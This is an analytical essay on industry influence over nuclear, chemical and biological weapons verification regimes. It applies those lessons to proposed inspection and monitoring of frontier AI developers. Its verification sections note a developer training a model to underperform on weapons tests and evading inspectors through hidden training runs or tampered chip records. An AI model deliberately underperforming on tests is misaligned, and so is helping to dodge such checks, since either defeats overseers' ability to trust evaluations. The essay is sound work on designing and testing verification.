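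Two differences therefore need explaining: which companies had a say while governments were writing the rules, and which companies must now admit international inspectors. Companies that had a say did not always get what they wanted. In 1998, for example, American officials went ahead with a proposal for clarification visits despite written objections from three trade associations.

*The effects of American scientific communities and industry*, Winzoski's 2007 thesis at the University of British Columbia, compares the chemical and biological cases directly. It draws on scientific and trade publications from 1965 to 2006 and on interviews with people who helped make American policy. Winzoski concludes that the chemical industry contributed enormously to the success of the chemical weapons treaty, while the drug and biotechnology industry played only a minor part in the rejection of the biological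 protocol. If so, what companies wanted only partly explains why inspections differ between the two regimes.

### Who owned the technology first

Governments built the first reactors and enrichment plants, so when they negotiated the NPT, they could ask their own officials how such plants worked. Chemical companies owned thousands of plants that few diplomats understood, so the negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention needed the companies' help. This difference in early ownership is a good explanation for why chemical companies had much more influence than nuclear companies.

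Ownership does not explain inspections well. Private companies dominate both the chemical and biotechnology industries, but only chemical companies receive international inspectors. State ownership also did not keep the IAEA out of nuclear plants in countries without nuclear weapons.

The relevant difference is who owned the civilian industry, since governments have run weapons programmes with all three technologies. Wright (1990), in *Preventing a Biological Arms Race*, describes a huge American network of laboratories, test sites and production plants for chemical and biological weapons in the 1950s and 1960s, with many ties to civilian institutions. Nuclear technology differed because governments also created its civilian industry.

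Private ownership did not guarantee companies influence over a treaty either. American companies could own reactors from 1954, but they had little separate influence on the NPT, which did not require inspections at their plants.

### Whether inspectors can measure the banned activity

An inspector can weigh plutonium or compare a phosgene plant's equipment with its declared output. Counting bacteria is of little use, because someone can grow a new stock from a single cell. Consistent with this difference, the nuclear and chemical regimes have routine inspections, while the biological regime has none. The difference does not obviously explain which companies had a say in the treaties.

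The match is less conclusive than it looks, because nuclear and chemical inspectors also work with considerable uncertainty. The IAEA adds seals and cameras at large reprocessing plants because accounting alone could miss enough plutonium for many bombs. Visitors under the biological protocol would have checked whether a plant's declared work made sense, which did not depend on counting bacteria. The industry veterans who planned trial inspections in 2004 took a similar approach.

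Governments facing the same technical limits also disagreed about the protocol's value. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, most countries other than the United States thought the protocol could increase confidence in compliance while protecting legitimate secrets. The United States wanted reliable detection, while European governments would accept a system that made cheating harder. The difficulty of measurement put the American standard out of reach, but governments could still choose a less demanding one.

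### How valuable the secrets were

Drug companies had more to lose from a careless or dishonest inspector than bulk chemical makers did. Klotz and colleagues cite a finding in American law that one strain of bacteria can represent a large share of a company's investment, and that losing it could cost billions of dollars. BWPP's *Civil society preparations for the 7th BWC Review Conference 2011*, written for a network of groups that support the biological weapons ban, disputes that monitoring commercial plants would be futile and would expose companies' secrets.

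However, PhRMA, the drug companies' association, supported the Chemical Weapons Convention. FAS's *Business backs the CWC* quotes a letter in which PhRMA's president urged the government to ratify the convention and prioritise the law to implement it. The Biotechnology Industry Organization, which represented more than 650 companies and affiliated organisations, also wrote to the Senate in support. These associations evidently did not object to every treaty with foreign inspectors, though they could still argue consistently that a living culture needs more protection than a chemical process.

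A government can also monitor a treaty for commercial harm after it takes effect, as the United States does with the chemical convention. It checks every year whether the limits on Schedule 1 chemicals are significantly harming chemical, biotechnology and drug companies, according to BioPharma-Reporter's *US Gov* (2013). For this review, the Commerce Department asks companies for comments. A similar review could have accompanied the biological protocol, though it would have come too late for a company that had already lost a valuable strain.

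The value of their secrets helps to explain why American companies resisted inspections so strongly, but it did not make inspections impossible. Enrichment technology is also commercially valuable and often classified, but states without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on it. European drug companies had valuable strains and processes too, and they worked with governments that supported the biological protocol.

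### What companies stood to gain or lose

American companies would have lost some exports if the United States had stayed out of the chemical convention, because negotiators designed its trade restrictions mainly to penalise non-members, according to The CBW Conventions Bulletin. The biological protocol offered drug companies no comparable reward for accepting visits, and they faced no comparable loss if it failed.

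The trade penalties explain the chemical industry's lobbying in 1997 better than they explain its earlier support. The board of the Chemical Manufacturers Association endorsed a treaty in October 1987, about five years before negotiators finished the text. Winzoski (2011), in *Opting Out of the Iron Triangle*, argues that the industry changed its position largely to repair a public image damaged by Agent Orange and other scandals. American chemical companies had also refused to produce binary weapons, in which two chemicals mix to form a nerve agent. Winzoski draws on studies of American regulation, according to which an industry will accept apparently costly rules if they improve its image and protect its long-term profits.

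Inspections could help chemical companies repair their bad reputation by showing that they no longer made weapons. Drug companies had the opposite concern, because a company that nobody suspected might start to look guilty if weapons inspectors arrived.

Biotechnology companies sometimes support binding rules. Leading suppliers of synthetic DNA want Congress to make screening compulsory, partly because their competitors would then have to pay for it too. These suppliers have different interests from the drug companies of the 1990s, and screening exposes them to less risk than foreign inspectors would. Still, their support is good evidence that companies' positions depend more on the terms of a rule than on a general dislike of regulation.

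The nuclear case fits this explanation less well. The NPT makes safeguards a condition of many nuclear sales, so a power company in a country without nuclear weapons has a commercial reason to accept inspectors. That did not give the company a voice in the negotiations, and may even have weakened its position, since an operator that needs foreign fuel cannot easily refuse the conditions attached to it.

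### How early companies were consulted

The chemical industry began supporting negotiations in 1978 and held practice inspections before the treaty was final. But in 1998 the White House announced its position on the biological protocol without consulting the drug industry association PhRMA. Supporters of biological inspections noticed this difference. In *The bioweapons convention's impact on bioindustry*, Sullivan and Gorka (2000) recommended the managed access procedures that negotiators had developed with chemical companies, and expected the same approach to work for drug companies. CSIS (2004) hoped that drug and biotechnology companies could become as valuable a partner as the chemical industry had been.

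PhRMA, however, endorsed the aims of the biological convention in May 1996, five years before the protocol negotiations collapsed, so its members had time to develop detailed proposals. Although officials consulted them badly, the companies had an opportunity to take part.

Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Early consultation may have made chemical companies more willing to accept inspections, but officials may also have found the companies easier to consult because the companies already wanted a treaty. Early advice does not seem to guarantee lasting influence. Business executives helped write the Acheson-Lilienthal report in 1946, but nuclear companies had little say in the NPT two decades later.

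Consultation probably affected the quality of the rules more than whether companies wanted them. Chemical companies helped make inspections workable, and drug companies might have done the same if officials had held more trials at private plants. Neither industry had much reason to volunteer for inspections that would bring it no benefit.

### Whether state agencies had secrets of their own

When the United States rejected the protocol in July 2001, it said the text would put "national security and confidential business information at risk" (quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2025). Accounts that blame only the drug industry overlook the national security concern. American agencies were running secret biodefence projects at the time, some of them legally controversial.

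Governments with weapons secrets also limited inspections in the nuclear and chemical regimes. The NPT does not require safeguards in the five recognised nuclear weapon states. In the chemical negotiations, the United States proposed in 1984 letting challenge inspectors go anywhere at any time, but it backed away from this in 1991 to protect sensitive military sites. Both regimes kept inspections because the nuclear powers had exempted themselves and the chemical negotiators had compromised on managed access.

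The biological protocol also contained concessions to the American government, including limits on which defence facilities a state had to declare, so its failure needs a further explanation. One possibility is that members of the chemical convention had to destroy their weapons and so expected to have less to hide, while the United States intended to continue its biodefence work. This distinction is only partial, because the chemical convention also permits some protective research.

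Government agencies' efforts to protect their secrets explain several limits on inspection in all three regimes, but they do not explain which companies had influence. The evidence is also only circumstantial on the most important question, which is how much the biodefence projects affected the final decision.

### Explanations that leave companies out

Some scholars give companies little part in explaining the differences between the regimes. Kelle (2014), in *Prohibiting Chemical and Biological Weapons*, calls verification the most obvious difference between the chemical and biological regimes and attributes it mainly to timing. When governments negotiated the biological convention around 1970, they did not agree that it needed verification. By the late 1980s, they had become worried about violations of that convention and East-West relations had improved, so they built verification into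 the chemical treaty.

Kelle's account explains the original treaties convincingly, and it fits his broader point that the conditions in which governments create an institution can shape it for decades. It explains less about the 1990s, when governments had the new chemical convention as a model and still failed to add inspections to the biological convention.

*WMD Compliance and Enforcement in a Changing Global Context* (Wunderlich, Müller and Jakob, 2021) compares all three regimes and argues that success depends less on the type of measure than on whether governments, especially the great powers, are committed and united. Industry offered to help with the chemical convention in 1987, after Moscow had changed its policy, which supports this argument. But commitment is an incomplete explanation, because it leaves open why governments were willing to accept the burdens of one treaty and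 not another. Companies and defence agencies can both affect those burdens.

### A statistical study of chemical companies

In a 2017 University of Georgia dissertation, *The Role of Multinational Corporations in Chemical Nonproliferation*, Liu used statistics to examine whether countries where large chemical companies operate are more likely to ratify the Chemical Weapons Convention and pass laws to apply it.

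The study counted the foreign subsidiaries of 20 chemical companies listed in the United States, including Dow, DuPont and Monsanto, using their annual filings from 1994 to 2014. The companies had subsidiaries in 110 countries, ranging from one in Iceland to 119 in Germany. Liu also recorded when each country ratified the convention and when it first passed a law specific enough to count as implementing it, such as a chemical weapons act rather than a general anti-terrorism law. Under these criteria, 89 countries had implemented the convention by 2013.

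Liu then used logistic regression, a method for estimating the odds of an event, to model whether a country would ratify in a given year if it had not already done so. In simplified form, the model is:

**log odds of ratifying = baseline + a × subsidiaries + b × chemical exports + c × (subsidiaries × chemical exports) + other factors**

The other factors include income, population, democracy, membership in other weapons agreements and the passage of time. The term with *c* lets the influence of subsidiaries depend on how much the country exports. Liu applied the same model to implementing laws.

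Export figures were missing for nearly 22 per cent of the original observations. Liu tried omitting the incomplete records, estimating the missing values and treating them as zero, and preferred the last method. It showed no significant effect of subsidiaries on ratification. Liu reports a significant positive effect on implementing laws in countries that export chemicals, but the published table does not support that claim. It gives *c* as 0.008 with a standard error of 0.0072, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.006 to 0.022 and includes zero. The other two methods give clearer positive estimates for implementing laws, so the result depends heavily on the choice of method.

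Liu also ran a Bayesian analysis, which estimates the missing figures as part of the model, and the pattern reversed. In a country with average exports, a one-standard-deviation increase in the number of subsidiaries roughly doubled the odds of ratification, with a 95 per cent range of about 1.5 to 2.6 times. For implementing laws, the equivalent range was about 0.95 to 1.4 times, which is compatible with no effect.

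The second Bayesian model also has a technical problem. Liu ran two simulations from different starting points, and they did not agree on the terms representing the passage of time. The diagnostic comparing them was about 6 for those terms, when it should be close to 1. This makes the model's other estimates less trustworthy too.

Liu concludes that multinational companies have a positive influence, but the statistics support this only weakly and inconsistently. Even a consistent result would have been hard to interpret, because the countries multinationals choose to invest in may be more likely to join treaties anyway. The study also covers only the period after negotiators had finished the convention, so it cannot show whether companies improved the text.

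Liu's case studies suggest that companies might influence practice after a treaty takes effect through the standards they set for suppliers. Germany's BASF and Saudi Arabia's SABIC set such standards, so a local firm may improve its own checks to win their business. But Saudi Arabia ratified the convention in 1996, did not begin to implement it in law until 2005 and still had very limited controls on sensitive chemicals when Liu wrote. SABIC is 70 per cent state-owned, so state ownership does not prevent a company from adopting strict rules.

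Liu warns against applying these findings to the other regimes, because nuclear companies have close ties to governments and biotechnology is private and fragmented. Yet fragmentation does not seem to explain why biotechnology companies never organised behind a treaty as chemical companies did. According to a fact sheet in the archive of the Federation of American Scientists, the 193 companies in the Chemical Manufacturers Association owned more than 90 per cent of American capacity for basic chemicals. PhRMA had fewer members, slightly more than 100, and was organised enough to negotiate detailed positions, so it could have supported inspections if its members had wanted them.

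### Which explanations survive

The table shows how well each explanation fits the record.

| Explanation | Chemical: voice and inspections | Nuclear: inspections, little voice | Biological: voice, no inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owned the technology first | Fits the strong voice | Fits the weak voice | Fits the voice, but not the lack of inspections |
| Whether inspectors can measure the activity | Fits | Fits, despite large errors at some plants | Partly; many governments still wanted visits |
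| Value of companies' secrets | Fits | Fails; valuable secrets did not prevent inspections | Partly; European companies were more cooperative |
| Gain from joining, loss from staying out | Fits, if gains include reputation | Partly; explains acceptance but not the weak voice | Fits |
| How early companies were consulted | Fits, but may be an effect of their support | Fails; early advice brought little later influence | Partly; PhRMA had a position by 1996 |
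| State agencies' own secrets | Partly; narrowed inspections | Fits the exemption for nuclear powers | Fits, on circumstantial evidence |

Three regimes are too few to separate the effects of six possible causes, especially since several occurred together. Chemical companies, for example, owned their plants, made products that inspectors could measure, stood to gain from a treaty and joined the talks early. Comparisons within a single industry are more informative, such as PhRMA's different positions on two treaties or the contrast between American and European drug companies. They still leave out a great deal, and most of the detailed evidence is American. Winzoski studied American policy, and Liu's statistics cover only companies listed in the United States.

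Early ownership is still the best explanation for why chemical and nuclear companies differed in how much influence they had, but it does not explain why biotechnology companies escaped inspection. The strongest explanation for that is that inspections would have produced less certain results, American companies had little to gain from them, and American agencies had secrets to protect. Poor consultation and the value of companies' secrets also made agreement harder, but other governments and industries overcame similar problems.

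How much each of those three causes mattered remains uncertain. The protocol would probably have failed even with PhRMA's support if the biodefence agencies' objections were decisive, but trade advantages like those in the chemical convention might have changed the outcome if the companies' lack of any benefit mattered more. Winzoski's finding that industry played a minor role suggests the agencies' objections mattered more, but American negotiators also weakened the protocol at the companies' request, so the two causes were not entirely separate.

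## Proposals for involving AI developers in verification

If the pattern of the older regimes holds, AI developers will strongly influence any treaty on frontier AI, because they own the technology and few officials understand it as well as they do. Whether they would admit inspectors is harder to predict. AI resembles chemistry in who owns it, nuclear power in the equipment it needs, and biology in how easily its product multiplies.

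### Where the analogies hold and break

Private companies built both frontier AI and the chemical industry, but only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, whereas chemical companies ran thousands of plants. Officials could therefore consult all the frontier developers together, and each developer would have far more influence than any single chemical company did.

Training one of the largest AI models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can count much as they count fuel assemblies at a reactor. The analogy no longer applies once training ends, because chips do not become part of the model the way plutonium becomes part of a bomb. The finished model is a file that can run on far fewer chips than it took to train.

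The file containing a model's weights resembles a bacterial culture in that a thief can copy it and leave the original intact, so a stock-take would not reveal the loss. Like a drug company's production strain, it can also hold most of the value of years of research. AI inspectors have one advantage over biological inspectors, because they can query a model without taking any of it away. The number of queries would need a limit, since a large set of answers can be used to train a rival model, a technique known as distillation.

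Chemical companies faced trade penalties if their country stayed out of the Chemical Weapons Convention. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) suggests that AI agreements could attract members by sharing safe applications of the technology. Easier access to advanced chips might be a stronger incentive, at least for countries that import them. American developers would gain mainly from rules that also bound their competitors. Government secrets could be a greater obstacle to verification than commercial ones, because intelligence agencies and armed forces use the developers' models.

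### What developers would have to disclose

A promise to develop AI safely is too vague for an inspector to check. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, therefore examines how governments could turn such goals into concrete claims. It distinguishes verification based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, which roughly means relying on people, mathematics and hardware respectively.

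No treaty contains any of these methods yet. The table shows how each might work, with some protections borrowed from the chemical convention.

| Method | What the developer discloses | To whom | Protection for secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre inspections | Sites, chip numbers, large training runs | Its own government, then inspectors | Figures in broad bands, managed access |
| Monitoring on chips | Fingerprints of models, parts of the training record | Inspectors | Re-runs on a sealed computer at the developer's site |
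| Evaluators inside the company | Unreleased models, internal records, access to staff | Named evaluators | Confidentiality agreements |
| Low-disclosure tests | A test result and a fingerprint of the model | Inspectors or another government | Neither side sees the model or the questions |

### Inspecting data centres

A developer could report its data centres to a national authority, as chemical companies report their plants. Inspectors would visit some of the data centres, count the machines, read serial numbers and compare the power supply with what the developer reported. The inspectors would not need to see a model or a customer's data, so staff could log out of every computer before the visit.

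Governments might not want to reveal where their largest data centres are. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, points out that nearly all states have disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons were based. Baker adds that states currently give AI security a lower priority, so they may tolerate less intrusion.

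Secret data centres are a harder problem, as secret nuclear sites were for the IAEA. Very few companies make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could compare the number sold to a country with the number they find there. But sales records are already unreliable, given how many restricted Nvidia chips appear to have reached China. Inspectors would also need intelligence from governments and the right to visit suspicious buildings.

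### Checking a declared training run

Inspectors could adapt nuclear material accountancy to track computing operations instead of plutonium. A treaty could, for example, cover every training run above 10²⁵ operations. An American bill that circulated in October 2026 used that figure to define frontier models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

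A developer declares one run, which used 50,000 chips for 60 days. Each chip can perform 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. The developer reports 40 per cent utilisation, the share of that top speed the chips achieved on average. The total is:

**operations = chips × seconds × top speed × utilisation**

**50,000 × 5,184,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁶**

The inspector compares this with an estimate based on the size of the model and its training data. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (one of the numbers that make up the model) for each token (a word or part of a word in the training data). A model with 500 billion parameters and 34.6 trillion tokens would need 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3.46 × 10¹³) operations, which is also about 1.04 × 10²⁶, so the declaration is consistent. This check requires the developer to reveal the parameter and token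 counts, which many companies keep secret, so it might show them only on site.

Next, the inspector has to find out whether the site did more work than the developer declared. Assume the inspector can establish the number of chips to within 1 per cent, the running time to within 2 per cent and the utilisation to within 10 per cent. If these are independent standard deviations, the combined error is:

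**√(1² + 2² + 10²) ≈ 10.2 per cent, or about 1.06 × 10²⁵ operations**

This error is slightly larger than the treaty's threshold. To keep false alarms to 5 per cent, the inspector would have to ignore any surplus below about 1.75 × 10²⁵ operations (1.65 standard deviations). The developer could train a second, undeclared model with 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations and would usually escape detection.

Almost all of this error comes from utilisation. If the inspector could measure utilisation to within 3 per cent, the combined error would fall to 3.7 per cent and the alarm level to about 6.4 × 10²⁴ operations. The inspector would then detect a hidden run at the threshold about four times in five.

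Better measurement would leave some problems unsolved. Many AI chips work about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so an inspector who assumed the wrong format could misjudge the total computation by a factor of two. The inspector also could not tell from the total whether the chips were training a model or answering customers' questions.

### Monitoring on the chips

The chips themselves could supply better evidence. Baker considers mechanisms built into advanced chips and draws on a design by the researcher Yonadav Shavit, which works roughly as follows:

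1. From time to time, each chip records a fingerprint of the model it is working on. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if any part of the model changes, and nobody can reconstruct the model from it.
2. The developer keeps a record of the training, including the data, the settings and copies of the model saved along the way.
3. Inspectors read the fingerprints from a random sample of chips, and the developer has to match each one to a declared run.
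4. Inspectors choose a short stretch of training and repeat it from one saved copy to the next. If the result matches, the record for that stretch is probably genuine.

Sampling chips is much more likely to detect a hidden run than adding up operations. In the example above, a hidden run at the threshold would occupy about 4,800 of the 50,000 chips for the full 60 days. Inspectors who sampled only 30 chips would have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one of them, provided the chips' records covered the whole period and nobody had altered them.

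That condition is difficult to meet, because the developer possesses the chips and may have a government's help in tampering with them. Inspectors would still have to examine some of them in person. Baker's rough calculations suggest that these inspections would cost about the same as nuclear ones or less, if the rules covered only very large training runs in data centres. The estimate also depends on developers being unable to do the same work on consumer chips. The monitoring technology itself needs more research before anyone can say what it would cost.

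### Evaluators inside companies

Hardware checks show how much computing a developer did but very little about what the resulting model can do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers slow the growth of their models' capabilities. The first step in his plan was for companies to admit embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access similar to an employee's.

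Anthropic agreed in October to an independent assessment by METR. The following month, METR reported that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). An inspector could not have learned this by counting the chips in a data centre.

An embedded evaluator sees more of a company's secrets than an OPCW inspector does but has less legal backing, because the company invites the evaluator and can withdraw the invitation unless a law prevents it. Confidentiality agreements protect the company, but the public also needs protection, such as a right for evaluators to report serious concerns to a regulator without the company's permission.

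The United States seems unlikely to give Chinese evaluators this kind of access, or China to give it to Americans. Under the START I treaty, American and Russian inspectors permanently monitored certain missile facilities, but their job was to check vehicles and containers large enough to hold an item that the treaty limited. New START dropped even this monitoring, possibly because of the cost. Embedded evaluators are therefore more promising as a national measure, with other governments receiving only their conclusions.

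### Tests that reveal little about a model

Rival governments might accept a test that reveals only its result. The developer would first hand over a fingerprint of its model. It would then load the model onto a sealed computer that both sides had examined, and the other side would load its test questions. The computer would check that the model matched the fingerprint, run the test, report a score and erase everything. This would suit tests of a model's weapons knowledge, where governments may classify the questions.

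Both sides would have to trust the sealed computer, and each would suspect the other of having altered it. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique, can show that a calculation was done correctly without revealing its contents. They require less trust in the equipment but take far more computing than the original calculation, so they are poorly suited to the largest models.

Neither method guarantees that the test is valid. A developer could train a model to do badly on questions about weapons, or test one model and use another. Inspectors could address the second problem by checking fingerprints on working chips. Shih and colleagues acknowledge that the available mechanisms are not equally mature and need further testing with officials and industry.

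### The July letter and the November plan

Staff at AI developers have asked for some of this work to begin. On 28 July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on its first day, including Amodei (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026), and more than 1,200 by the next day (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

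The letter asks the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that becomes necessary. It does not call for an immediate slowdown, which probably made it easier to sign. OpenAI, as a company, said it hoped to contribute to this work under the government's leadership.

In September six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) goes further and sets out five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier as a whole.

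Under the speed limit, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. The government could also block training or releases, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Amodei still considers a general pause neither feasible nor desirable.

Anthropic has adopted its own waiting period of only 14 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström found this so inadequate that he was almost speechless (Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). The company may lengthen the period, and has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The gap between 14 days and 60 is evidence for Amodei's view that only a law can ensure that every company complies.

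A waiting period would be unusually hard to verify. An inspector would have to establish how a company's researchers used a model internally, which does not depend on how many chips they used. Embedded evaluators could check the company's internal records, but a foreign government would have to trust their findings. A limit on large training runs would be a better subject for a first international agreement.

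### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called the November plan "regulatory capture". He argued that large developers could afford the fixed costs of compliance, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that the system would not work for businesses' many small custom models. In October he had objected that the draft bill's threshold of 10²⁵ operations would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

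His point about fixed costs is sound, and critics of the chemical convention and of compulsory DNA screening made it too, but it mainly concerns where to set the threshold. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially those that users can download and strip of their safeguards. Baker adds that thresholds may have to fall over time, because better methods let developers train a dangerous model with less computing power. Exempting every small developer would therefore leave a gap in verification.

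Setting separate thresholds for declarations and inspections, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, is a partial solution. A small AI developer could report its training runs once a year, while inspectors would visit only the largest sites.

Other critics want regulation but do not trust the companies to design it. Karpf (2026) asks in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was leading the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, also rejects leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Their concern is reasonable, but officials can take a company's technical advice without letting it set the thresholds or penalties.

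Sacks prefers product liability to a system of approvals, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Liability would give developers a reason to be careful and would burden small companies less than approvals would. But courts award damages only after someone has been harmed, and no company could pay for a catastrophe. Liability also wouldn't give another government evidence that American developers were complying with an agreement.

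### Talks between governments

The United States and China have started to talk about AI, but they have not announced any way of checking each other's AI developers. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). They also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

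In Shenzhen in November, President Trump and President Xi agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The agreement would be very difficult to verify, because the same weapon can operate with or without a human's approval.

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 to reach a deal in 2027 on keeping humans in control of AI (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026)). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has endorsed the idea. The UN General Assembly decided in 2025 to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments, but it gave neither the power to conduct inspections.

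These steps are modest, but the nuclear record suggests they can still matter. Baker found that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. For instance, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones.

### Trial inspections before a treaty

Governments and chemical companies tested inspections years before the Chemical Weapons Convention was ready, and AI developers could take part in similar trials. A developer could volunteer one data centre and declare the training runs there. A separate team would hide an undeclared run on some of the chips, and inspectors would try to find it. Afterwards, the company's security staff would list everything the inspectors had learned but did not need to know. The trial would show how often inspectors miss a violation and how much confidential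 information they learn.

METR's work at Anthropic is useful preparation for such a trial, but METR was studying the company's models and safety practices and did not test whether outsiders could catch a false declaration.

Cost should not prevent a trial if most of the machines keep running. If computing time costs $2 per chip per hour, stopping all 50,000 chips in the earlier example would cost $100,000 an hour. That is close to the highest cost that any of the first seven American companies inspected under the chemical convention reported for an entire inspection. Inspectors would therefore have to work while the machines are running, as they do at chemical plants.

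The legal obstacles are more serious. American export rules also cover sharing know-how with foreign nationals, so a Chinese inspector might need a licence to enter a facility. Competition law may discourage developers from agreeing on common limits. According to Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, Congress already has an antitrust bill of the kind they asked for. Many data centres belong to cloud companies, whose other customers would want assurances about their data.

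Security agencies could stop a trial even if a company wanted one. The NSA already tries to limit who sees the companies' work on cryptography, and it would be reluctant to let foreign inspectors near the machines involved. For the biological protocol, the US government never carried out the thorough assessment of inspections that Congress had ordered. The same could happen with AI trials, so a law requiring them would need a deadline and an agency that wanted them to succeed.

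The first trials could avoid most of these problems by using American inspectors at an American site, followed by inspectors from an ally such as Britain. A joint trial with China could be held at a small data centre in a third country, with an openly available model and no valuable secrets on site. It would reveal little about how either government would behave at its most sensitive sites, but engineers from both countries could find out whether the chip records and sealed computers work.

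Volunteers would probably be the more careful companies, so a successful trial would not prove that inspectors could catch a company determined to cheat. The hidden run would partly make up for this if the team hiding it were free to deceive the inspectors. A failed trial would also be useful, because it would show negotiators which promises they could not yet verify.
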